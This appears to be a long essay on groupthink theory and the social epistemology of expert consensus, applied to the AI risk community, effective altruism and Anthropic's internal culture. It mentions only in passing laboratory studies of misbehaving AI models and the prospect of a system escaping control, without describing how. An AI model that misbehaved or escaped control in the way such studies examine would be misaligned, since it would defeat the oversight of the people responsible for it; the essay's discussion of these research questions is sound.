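Laboratory studies have given little support to Janis's claim that cohesion makes groupthink more likely. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave teams of students a personnel problem at an imaginary school. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers, and she trained their leaders either to press their own solution or to invite others. Teams whose leaders pressed their own solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members were friends. Esser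 (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews this and ten other laboratory studies and finds weak support or none for the claim. In some of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. This makes sense if people find it safer to disagree with friends, and Janis had noticed that people who feel accepted conform less openly.

Historical evidence is similar. In 1992, Philip Tetlock, who later studied superforecasters, and his colleagues compared accounts of ten government decisions with an ideal pattern of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases fitted the pattern. But faulty structure and procedures strongly predicted how far a group sought agreement, whereas cohesion and stress barely did. *In no uncertain terms*, a more recent paper reporting experiments, also found no effect of cohesion on group decisions when uncertainty was low.

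Two parts of the theory have reasonable support. Leaders who push their own view narrow the discussion, and careless procedures tend to come before bad results. A study of 19 international crises, which Janis co-wrote, found that American presidents and their advisers got worse results when their decision-making had more faults. The finding about leaders is less impressive than it sounds because, as Aldag and Fuller point out, a leader who doesn't let the group explore alternatives will, almost by definition, leave it with fewer of them.

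There is very little evidence that the eight symptoms of groupthink form a package with a common cause. When a researcher gave 284 people a commercial groupthink questionnaire, the items meant to measure the same symptom were only weakly related, with reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a role-playing experiment. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that two held up, while seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

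Esser thinks it is too early to pass judgment, and the laboratory evidence does have a serious weakness. Telling a few students that they are likely to get on doesn't recreate the conditions of a cabinet at war. These experiments can't refute Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, but they don't give his supporters a reason to extend it to other groups either. Robert Baron concluded in a 2005 review that Janis had identified the symptoms correctly but was wrong about the conditions that produce them. Baron thought that people suppress dissent and overrate their group's opinions in all sorts of ordinary groups, even when there is no crisis and the members aren't especially close. If so, a critic can find some symptoms of groupthink almost anywhere, including among people who turn out to be right.

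### Why groupthink is easy to find after a failure

Most case studies of groupthink start from a disaster and look backwards. Suppose 80% of committees, successful or not, show some self-censorship and some pressure on dissenters. A researcher who studies only failed committees will find these symptoms in 80% of them and may conclude that the symptoms caused the failures. To rule out this mistake, researchers have to examine successful committees just as closely.

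Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the process. Aldag and Fuller cite research in which people who learned that a group had done badly inferred that it had worked badly. James Esser and a co-author had a related problem studying the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. They found 88 statements in the official report that were relevant to groupthink theory, and twice as many indicated groupthink as indicated its absence. But they admitted that because they had no comparison group, the faults they found might fit any theory of bad decisions.

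By 1989, Janis required practically all the symptoms for a diagnosis of groupthink, along with the conditions that precede them and the faults in decision-making that follow. Many people now use the word to mean only that a group agrees too readily. Aldag has no objection to that usage, provided nobody treats it as confirmation of Janis's theory.

Janis was also writing about small groups making decisions. The board of an AI company or the staff of a regulator could suffer from groupthink in his sense. A research field has thousands of members, most of whom have never met, so something else has to explain why they agree.

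### Shared evidence, selection and cascades

The most innocent explanation for agreement among experts is that they have seen the same evidence and understood it. Their agreement is then worth about as much as that evidence, and a layperson who can't read the studies can reasonably rely on what the experts say. But if a thousand experts have all read the same study, their agreement is still based on only one study.

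Agreement can also arise from a selection effect, when the people who join a group already hold its view. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards belief in God, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion more than 70% did. The specialists may know arguments that their colleagues don't. Religious people are also probably more attracted to the subject. As with the AI safety leaders' high estimates, we can't tell from a survey which explanation is right, but neither requires anyone to have pressured anyone else.

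In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the process in 1992. Suppose people choose one after another between two options, one of which is right. Each has a private clue that points to the right option with probability 2/3. They can see what earlier people chose, but not the clues those people had. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

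The first person follows their only clue. The second also follows their own clue, even if it contradicts the first person's choice, because the evidence is then tied. Their choices therefore reveal their clues. If the choices match, a third person with a contrary clue is outweighed two to one and copies them. Everyone after that copies too, because the third person would have made the same choice whatever their clue, so that choice adds no evidence. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two.

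The probabilities for each pair are

both right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

split: 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 4/9

A wrong cascade can start with the first pair, or with the second if the first pair split, and so on. Its total probability is

1/9 × (1 + 4/9 + (4/9)² + …) = (1/9) / (1 − 4/9) = 1/5

The crowd therefore ends up wrong 20% of the time, whether it has ten thousand members or ten million. If 101 people instead wrote down their clues in private and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

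A cascade differs from groupthink because each person acts sensibly. Nobody in this example is afraid to disagree, and they need not even like each other. A cascade is also easier to break. If a later person publishes a contrary clue, and not just a choice, the known clues stand at two to one. The next person with a contrary clue then has two clues on each side and will follow their own. Members of a group suffering from groupthink would probably find a reason to dismiss the new clue.

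### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Most experts neither copy each other completely nor judge independently. Suppose *n* equally reliable people each estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If a single estimate has variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

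*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the correlation *r* between judges' errors is 0.3, 100 judges are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent judges. Adding another 900 people of the same kind leaves the figure at about 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. Ten such judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. If ten more came from a different field and their errors were unrelated to the first ten's, the twenty together would be equivalent to 5.4, which is higher than the figure for a thousand people from one field.

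*Making better decisions in groups* gives two reasons why people's errors become correlated. They may have learned from similar experience or evidence, or they may have adjusted to each other's opinions. Keeping people apart before they answer removes only the second cause.

The *r* in the formula describes how far experts share errors, so it can't be estimated from how closely they agree. Chemists, for example, agree almost perfectly about the boiling point of water because they are all right. To measure how far experts share errors, we need questions with known answers, and we have none for human extinction. Anyone who claims that the experts on AI risk are equivalent to only three independent people is guessing at *r*, as is anyone who counts each of them as independent.

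### When an outsider can trust a consensus

Philosophers have tried to find signs of a trustworthy consensus that laypeople can check for themselves. Alvin Goldman, in a 2001 paper on choosing between rival experts, listed five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what credentials and assessments they have from people who know the field
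- what interests or biases might influence them
- how often they have been right before

Goldman was cautious about treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a guru's followers would believe whatever the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. Agreement from a follower who would have noticed at least some of the guru's mistakes adds a little. He thought track records were often the best of the five sources of evidence, because a layperson who could never have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it happened. Track records are least useful for judging warnings about events that have never happened.

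Miriam Solomon argued in a 2006 paper on groupthink and the wisdom of crowds that discussing a question until everyone agrees can suppress relevant data, and that combining people's separate judgments often works better. John Stuart Mill had valued dissent for the debate it provokes, but Solomon valued it because dissenters often hold evidence that would be lost if they gave in. This is a good reason to publish the full spread of experts' estimates instead of a joint statement, though discussion is still useful because it lets people discover that one of them has misread the question.

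Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reviews the debate over when outsiders may infer knowledge from agreement. His own answer, which he gave in 2013, is that they may do so when knowledge is the best explanation of why the experts agree. The rival explanations include a shared bias and a common enemy. He gives three conditions that together make them unlikely:

- *Social calibration*: the experts use the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic categories, so that they mean the same thing by what they agree on.
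- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: several different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background and interests, so a shared bias is less likely to explain their agreement.

Calibration and diversity are in tension, because years of shared training teach people the same methods and may also give them the same blind spots. Still, Miller's conditions are a stricter test than counting signatures on something like the 2023 statement on extinction, since its signers may have meant very different things by it.

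A belief can be true even if the agreement behind it doesn't meet the conditions. The sociologist David Bloor held that social factors should explain scientists' beliefs whether they are true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes this position as denying any explanatory role to facts and evidence. One can think that facts and evidence do help explain beliefs and still accept that true beliefs also spread through friendship, fashion and ambition. If groupthink entirely explains why a community believes something, an outsider should ignore the community's agreement and look at its arguments, which are no weaker for being popular.

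### Smoking and stomach ulcers

By the mid-1960s, the consensus that smoking causes lung cancer met Miller's conditions well. Researchers had compared cancer patients with other people and had followed healthy doctors for years to see who fell ill. Others had painted tobacco tar on mice and identified carcinogens in smoke. These methods have different weaknesses, so one mistake could hardly have produced all the results. The consensus also met the diversity condition well. The US government let tobacco companies veto candidates for the committee that reviewed the evidence, and the committee still concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

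The best-known dissenter was Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. He took consulting fees from the tobacco industry, which by Goldman's criteria is a reason to discount his opinion, but his argument still needed an answer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave one in 1959. If smokers were nine times more likely than nonsmokers to get lung cancer and smoking was harmless, the hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a cause.

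The medical consensus about stomach ulcers was wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and most thought that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach for long. In the early 1980s two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of patients with ulcers. Later trials showed that antibiotics could cure most of these patients, and in 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended the treatment.

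The older view would have passed some of the tests. Gastroenterologists shared their standards, and evidence from physiology, surgery and drug trials supported the correct claim that acid mattered. The claim that bacteria didn't matter had much weaker support. It relied heavily on a 1954 study that found no bacteria in biopsies from more than a thousand patients, but used a stain that shows them poorly. Many doctors accepted that result without checking it, much as people do in a cascade. Ulcers also usually came back when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs, which was a warning sign.

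So Miller's conditions would have supported half of what the doctors believed and raised doubts about the other half. But we reach this judgment in hindsight, which also weakens the case studies of groupthink. A fair test would apply the conditions to beliefs that are still in dispute and wait to see which beliefs turn out to be correct.

### What disagreement shows

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website, that a split among experts is a sign of an immature field. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think experts in a mature field wouldn't disagree this much about what a machine will do. AI companies can still build powerful systems in an immature field, because they "grow" them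 without understanding how they work. Immaturity is usually more reassuring, since people who don't understand atoms can't build an atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have called global thermonuclear war a serious danger. That case is too easy, since nobody needs advanced physics to see that such a war would be terrible. A better comparison is whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a question Edward Teller raised in 1942. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't, and their colleagues could check the work. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, which is a good reason to accept the claim that the field is immature.

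The field's immaturity doesn't favour the pessimists, though. If nobody understands these systems well enough to show that they will be safe, it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that they will be fatal, so confident estimates in either direction seem suspect. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis and tell readers to evaluate the arguments. Someone who accepts their point about immaturity could still reasonably want to slow AI down, because not knowing whether a machine is safe is a reason to be cautious about building it.

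Experts in a mature field can disagree too. Physicists have argued for a century about what quantum mechanics means, while agreeing on its predictions to many decimal places. It matters whether experts disagree about what will happen, as they clearly do over AI, or only about how to describe it.

A split among experts is evidence against groupthink across the whole field, since a field with that problem would be unlikely to contain two loud and hostile camps. But each camp can still have its own cascade, selection effects and pressure to conform, and counting the experts in each camp won't reveal this. Debate may also do little to resolve the disagreement, since the forecasters argued for eight weeks without converging.

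### Tests for any expert community

An outsider can apply the following checks both to people who warn of a danger and to people who dismiss it. If a group does poorly, its agreement should count for less, but that is no reason to believe the opposite.

- Did members reach their view from different kinds of evidence, or can most of them trace it to the same few texts and people?
- What did they believe before they joined, and what do those who left believe now?
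- Do they give the same answers anonymously as they do in public?
- Do their leaders announce a view before others have given theirs?
- Can members state the best objections in terms that their opponents accept, and do those who raise objections keep their jobs, funding and friends?
- Have they recorded predictions that could turn out wrong, and do they revise their views in both directions when the results come in?
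- Do people with different training, funders and politics reach the same conclusion when they examine the same evidence?

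## Whether the AI risk community fits the description of groupthink

Everyone in the AI risk community treats existential risk from AI as a priority, because that is how the community is defined. Their agreement on this point is no more a sign of groupthink than vegetarians' agreement about meat. How "AI safety" is defined can also affect how much agreement a survey finds. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the obvious definition, any work that reduces harm from AI, is at odds with how researchers in the field talk about it. A survey that leaves out people who study biased hiring software will probably find more agreement about extinction than one that includes them. To establish groupthink, critics therefore have to show that members share opinions that worrying about existential risk doesn't require, or that they would keep worrying if the evidence turned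 against them.

### What the critics allege

The most detailed version of the charge came from inside effective altruism. In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), Zoe Cremer grants that people who want to do as much good as possible with each dollar have a sensible reason to work with others who share their values, since they spend less time arguing. But she argues that over the years this habit makes a movement worse at noticing its mistakes, even if everyone means well. In her account, leaders hire and fund people who think as they do. Members treat the cleverest leaders as authorities and hesitate to question them for fear of looking slow. People who feel out of place leave or never join. Small disagreements remain welcome and reassure everyone that the movement is open to criticism, but few people examine its underlying assumptions.

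A later group of internal critics complained in *What actually is “value-alignment”?* that members who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that the person accepts a whole package of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just that the person wants to do good. Cremer and Luke Kemp made the related argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group had built the academic study of existential risk around its own ethics and hopes for technology. They wrote afterwards that some senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders.

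*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes four routes by which the community's ideas spread: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. A student might read about AI on a forum, take career advice from people who consider it the world's most important problem, and then enter a contest judged by the same people. But most young fields have advisers, meetings and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers who work on AI's present harms, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities.

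Shazeda Ahmed has also made a stronger claim. The notes to a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*, describe a community propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and trace much of that urgency to American hostility toward China. The four routes explain how urgency spreads, but they don't show that it has no outside cause. Hostility to China is a much better explanation for the urgency of people who want America to win the AI race than for that of people who want to end it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has proposed an international agreement in which the United States would work with China to stop the race.

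In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that mostly share an interest in transforming humanity or securing its distant future. They think the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, which they accuse of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

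DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an answer to how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI, which is a different question from why some people fear it. The bundle includes both people racing to build superintelligence and people who would ban it, so membership can't explain which side someone is on. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It may be informative about a premise that both sides share. Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, describes Yudkowsky's belief that AI will bring a glorious future if we get it right and extinction if we don't. Anyone who picks up from friends the idea that AI will be almost unlimited in power already has half the case for expecting either outcome.

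Sankar, the Palantir executive, made the crudest version of the charge. In a Fox News interview quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he called effective altruism a "doomsday cult" that had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before AI "was a thing". His history is wrong, because researchers have worked on artificial intelligence under that name since the 1950s. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960, decades before effective altruism began, that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer.

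### Measurements and anecdotes

The best numerical evidence for Cremer's charge concerns ethical views. She compared community surveys of effective altruists with a survey of professional philosophers. Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, deontologists also consider duties and rights, and virtue ethicists judge actions by the character those actions express.

| View | Philosophers | Effective altruists, 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
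|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 23% | 69% | 64% | 81% |
| Deontology | 25% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 5% | 5% | 7% |

Suppose the movement drew its members from people whose views resembled the philosophers'. To get from 23% to 81% by selection alone, consequentialists would have to be

(0.81 / 0.19) ÷ (0.23 / 0.77) ≈ 14

times as likely to join as everyone else. This isn't absurd for a movement devoted to getting the best results. Cremer lists other possibilities herself, including shared reading, groupthink, and the chance that consequentialism is correct and effective altruists have noticed. A commenter on her post added that reducing the risk of extinction is good according to almost any ethical theory, so this uniformity may matter less for AI than for other causes.

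The same surveys show that the movement is mostly young, white, male, highly educated and not religious, and concentrated around London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer treats this as an indirect sign of similar thinking, and says direct data are scarce. The surveys cover all effective altruists, many of whom care more about malaria or farm animals than about AI. Her figures end in 2019, before most of today's AI safety researchers entered the field.

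The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as two of the movement's main wealthy supporters. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, lists grants that a fund associated with Tallinn recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for the campaign group Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. It reports that the first three people to share Coxon's resignation thread did so within 15 minutes, and that two of them worked for these organisations. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

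People who worry about the same thing will follow the same news and apply to the same donors, so neither fact shows that anyone took instructions. But sharing a funder does make these organisations less independent of each other than their separate names suggest. Measuring how concentrated the funding is would require the share of the whole community's budget that comes from its few largest donors, which can't be worked out from one fund's grants. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also paid for the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, so the community's own money partly funded even the best evidence about its opinions.

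Most of the remaining evidence is anecdotal. Cremer says that people move between organisations that give grants and organisations that receive them, but she knew of no data on how often. She names a dozen people whom members revere, among them Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Karnofsky. Other members of the movement had told her that they shared her worries but kept quiet because they feared losing respect or funding.

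Insiders who replied to Cremer confirmed part of this. One agreed that members defer to leaders without checking whether the leaders deserve it, and thought people trusted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's conclusions because they assumed its unpublished reasoning was good. Others pointed out that pioneers in machine learning and philosophy inspire the same awe, and that people doing the actual research are more sceptical than those on the edge of the movement. Cremer answered that she thought these habits harmful in a movement that wanted to act on behalf of all humanity, but had never called them abnormal.

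Much of the community does without academic peer review, which could have supplied some outside criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. One of Cremer's commenters defended the choice by arguing that reviewers who don't care about the long-term future will call the work useless. That may be true, but it also means that people who share that concern do most of the checking.

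### Inside Anthropic

Janis's theory fits the leadership of an AI company much better than it fits a movement of thousands. In November 2026 the Washington Post published a report by Nitasha Tiku on Anthropic's culture, based on accounts from more than ten current and former employees. According to the fullest retelling of the report, Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, candidates have to pass a culture interview, even for administrative and policy jobs. One applicant had to read Amodei's essays beforehand. Twice a month Amodei addresses the whole company in talks that staff call Dario Vision Quests. Some outsiders who joined discussions with Anthropic noticed that employees kept repeating his positions.

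The report also contains a remark comparing recruitment to joining a cult. Znews attributes it to a candidate in one paragraph and in another to a recruiter, who would know more about what the company wants. In February, Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* had already cited people close to the company who described a cult-like atmosphere, and Palazzolo's *The Cult of Anthropic* had cited researchers who called its staff "cultish". These three reports aren't independent observations if the journalists spoke to some of the same people, or if the word spread in a cascade, with sources picking it up from earlier articles.

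Ten people are about 0.2% of the 5,300 employees that The Week's *Anthropic* counts, and people with a grievance or a good story are more likely to talk to a reporter. Culture interviews are weak evidence of groupthink because many companies hold them. Stronger evidence would be whether a good engineer who thought extinction very unlikely could pass one, but nobody has reported testing this. Anthropic's dismissal of an employee it identified as the source of a leak about Amodei's views on Middle Eastern investment is also weak evidence, since most companies would fire someone for leaking. If Anthropic had fired the employee for disagreeing with Amodei, that would be good evidence of groupthink.

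The memoir of Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic for about eight months in 2022 and 2023, comes closer to Janis's idea of groupthink. Vendrov doubted that the company's commercial work served its mission. "I can't win any of the arguments," he wrote, and he concluded that he needed better ones. This looks a little like the absorption of group norms that Janis described, though Vendrov's doubts may simply have been wrong. He also found the leaders receptive to criticism. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* notes that he reconstructed much of this from memory and warned readers not to generalise from it.

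Most public dissent from Anthropic comes from people who think the company isn't acting on its fears about AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". Coxon made a similar complaint in September. People who think the fears are exaggerated may never join, or may leave without saying why, and in either case outsiders would not hear their objections.

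Janis recommended that groups bring in outside experts, and Anthropic has done this on some subjects. It has flown in dozens of religious scholars to discuss how to give its models a moral code and whether the models might be conscious. According to The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, many had to sign agreements not to reveal unpublished research. The agreements limited how freely those scholars could share what they learned, though they could still challenge the people they met.

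### Disagreement within the community

Estimates of the danger vary widely among people who worry about it. In the eight-week debate with sceptics, the concerned participants' final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%. They also disagree about strategy. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 specialists about how AI might cause a catastrophe, which research would help most, and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer asked them to give their own views and not defer to others. They didn't agree on the mistakes, but common answers included insularity and too little independent thought, which is more or less Cremer's charge.

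The sharpest dispute is over whether safety-minded people should build advanced AI at all. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a hostile essay, points out that the community's warnings about the power of superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading AI companies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, describes two AI safety advocates debating this question. Liron Shapira argued that Anthropic's existence makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Rob Miles thought the company was well placed to handle the problem, though he would have preferred that nobody were moving toward superintelligence.

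Just before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. At least 80 people signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories included Soares and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark urged investors to think twice. Even Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a partisan attack on the whole community, describes two opposed factions, one that wants Anthropic to win the race and one that wants the race stopped.

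The statement is good evidence that the community doesn't unite to defend its richest member, but poor evidence of what the signatories believe about extinction, because some of them want faster progress. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* calls the mix of signatories notable, and Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists among them Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerationism, the movement for developing AI as fast as possible.

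Critics also get answers. In October Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, published a list of decisions that made him doubt Anthropic, including abandoning its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei replied publicly and at length with a list of decisions that had cost the company money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Amodei for replying but disputes many of the details. The exchange doesn't fit Janis's description of mindguards, who keep objections from reaching the leader.

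*The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* mentions that effective altruists offered a $100,000 incentive for criticism of their movement and its priorities, and observes that friendly critiques tend to be received warmly on the movement's forum. Ahmed and colleagues, however, count prize competitions among the ways the community passes on its ideas. Whether a contest invites real dissent depends on who judges it and whether winning entries change what the movement funds.

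These disagreements would not reassure Cremer, because her theory predicts plenty of argument among people who share the same basic assumptions. But whether to build superintelligence or ban it is a major question, and the gap between 2.4% and 55% is large, so her picture of a movement that tolerates only marginal disagreement is too strong for the AI risk community in 2026. Still, nearly everyone in these disputes accepts that superintelligence is possible, may arrive within decades and would be very hard to control. An information cascade or shared reading could still account for those three beliefs.

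### How independent the outsiders are

Hinton and Bengio are the community's best-known outside supporters. Neither came from effective altruism or the rationalist movement, and both spent decades developing the technology they now fear, so they were unlikely to be looking for reasons to condemn it. Both voiced alarm publicly in the spring of 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. Hinton's alarm also came partly from his own technical work, which had led him to think that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains because they can copy and share what they learn.

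They aren't fully independent, though. They have known each other for decades, responded to the same few systems in the same few months, and could each see what the other was saying. Bengio had met the arguments years earlier, partly through a book by Stuart Russell, and has written that he hadn't taken them seriously enough. He came to react differently to an argument that others had made. That is still some evidence for the argument, since an expert who studies it and finds no flaw has tested it.

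Their risk estimates are less independent than their change of mind. Hinton usually puts the risk at 10% to 20%. He explained in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he lowered it because people he respected disagreed. This is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but anyone who treats his 10% to 20% as separate evidence from those people's estimates is counting their views twice. When he told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", he was comparing it with a figure that already included other people's views.

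The community also publicises the famous scientists who agree with it, so a list of endorsements is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. The three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, are a fairer sample because the judges chose them for their research, not their opinions about risk, and they split two to one. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* raises a further doubt about all three by quoting the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage, where the people who build AI count as authorities on what it will do to the world. Knowing how to train a neural network helps in judging what such systems might become capable of, but less in judging how governments or armies would respond.

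### The tests applied to those who warn

The community does badly on variety of evidence. Many members seem to have first encountered the argument through the same forums, career advisers and authors. Laboratory studies of misbehaving models and the attack on Hugging Face are newer kinds of evidence, but most of the community's leaders were worried long before either existed. This assessment rests more on description than on measurement. Researchers could survey members about what first persuaded them and what they now consider their best evidence.

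Several prominent members started out with different views. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence quickly, and only later decided that it was dangerous. Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute in 2012, then changed his mind and made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy. These histories suggest that not everyone arrived already convinced, but they don't show whether arguments or friends changed people's minds.

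People who leave the AI risk community could help to show whether its beliefs depend on social pressure, since such beliefs should fade once the pressure stops. Coxon and Sharma left Anthropic, and two safety researchers left Google DeepMind at about the same time as Coxon, according to the Free Press Journal. Coxon and the two from DeepMind remained very worried. But they left companies, not the community, and one of them, Josh Engels, went to work at METR. Someone who stops believing in the risk also has less reason to announce it, so the result of this test is unknown.

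It is also unknown whether members say the same things anonymously as in public, because the anecdotes conflict. Coxon says people in the industry are more frightened in private, while Cremer's contacts kept their doubts about the movement to themselves.

Leaders in the AI risk community tend to give their opinions first. Anthropic has asked at least one applicant to read the chief executive's opinions before an interview, and effective altruists have told Cremer and each other that they defer to a few admired thinkers. Amodei encourages discussion at his talks, and the wider community has several leaders who contradict one another, which reduces the problem. But the community is still weak on this point, because newcomers learn what the important people think before forming their own views.

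There is strong evidence that at least some members can state the objections well. The concerned forecasters could do so after eight weeks with their opponents, and Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, has published her own list of counterarguments to the case for extinction. It is unknown whether people who raise objections keep their jobs, funding and friends, because the only evidence is Cremer's reports of fear on one side and the friendly reception of some critics on the other.

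The AI risk community has a better record of prediction than most. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leading article from The Economist published in the Hindustan Times, credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting rapid progress in AI, and says many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their years-old blog posts. This record is strong on what AI can do, but that success doesn't automatically extend to predictions about what AI will do to humanity. Readers also tend to remember the blog posts that came true.

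The last test is whether people with different training, funders and politics agree, and the result is split. The median estimate among thousands of AI researchers, most of them outside the community, is a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and some people on both the American left and right want superintelligence banned. This is strong support for treating the risk as real. The community's leaders put the chance at 25%, but ordinary researchers and superforecasters generally give lower figures, so independent support for an estimate that high is weak.

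### The tests applied to those who dismiss the risk

The same tests should apply to the belief that existential risk from AI is negligible. Its defenders include sceptics inside AI companies, scholars of AI ethics, and accelerationists.

| Test | Those who warn | Sceptics in AI companies | AI ethics scholars | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of evidence | Weak | Unknown | Weak | Weak |
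| Views before joining and after leaving | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Same answers in private | Unknown | Weak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leaders don't speak first | Weak | Weak | Unknown | Weak |
| Fair account of objections | Strong | Unknown | Weak | Weak |
| Critics keep their place | Unknown | Weak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recorded predictions | Strong on AI's progress | Weak | Unknown | Unknown |
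| Agreement across training, funders and politics | Strong for some risk, weak for a high one | Weak | Weak | Weak |

AI companies, like the research field as a whole, probably attract optimists. They also discourage employees from speaking candidly. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Gebru lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said she resigned, and she said she was fired. She is a critic of the risk community, but her case is better documented than any comparable one within it. Employees also know what their chief executives think, and Nvidia's has publicly called for the industry not to slow down.

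Sceptics have made embarrassing predictions too. In January 2022 LeCun, then at Meta, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, language models could answer questions about this correctly. Most of the researchers in the 2025 AAAI survey shared his wider view that current methods have limits, and one bad forecast doesn't refute that view. But the forecast does show that sceptics need to write their predictions down as much as anyone.

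Scholars of AI ethics have varied evidence about present harms, from audits of software to interviews with workers, but little of it bears on whether a future system could escape control. On that question they often discuss the motives and intellectual ancestry of those who worry, as Gebru and Torres do, and Prospect says explicitly that the real counter-argument concerns framing, not probabilities. These scholars also have their own institutions. The paper on TESCREAL and the study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in the same 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and a handful of large American foundations funded the launch of Gebru's institute.

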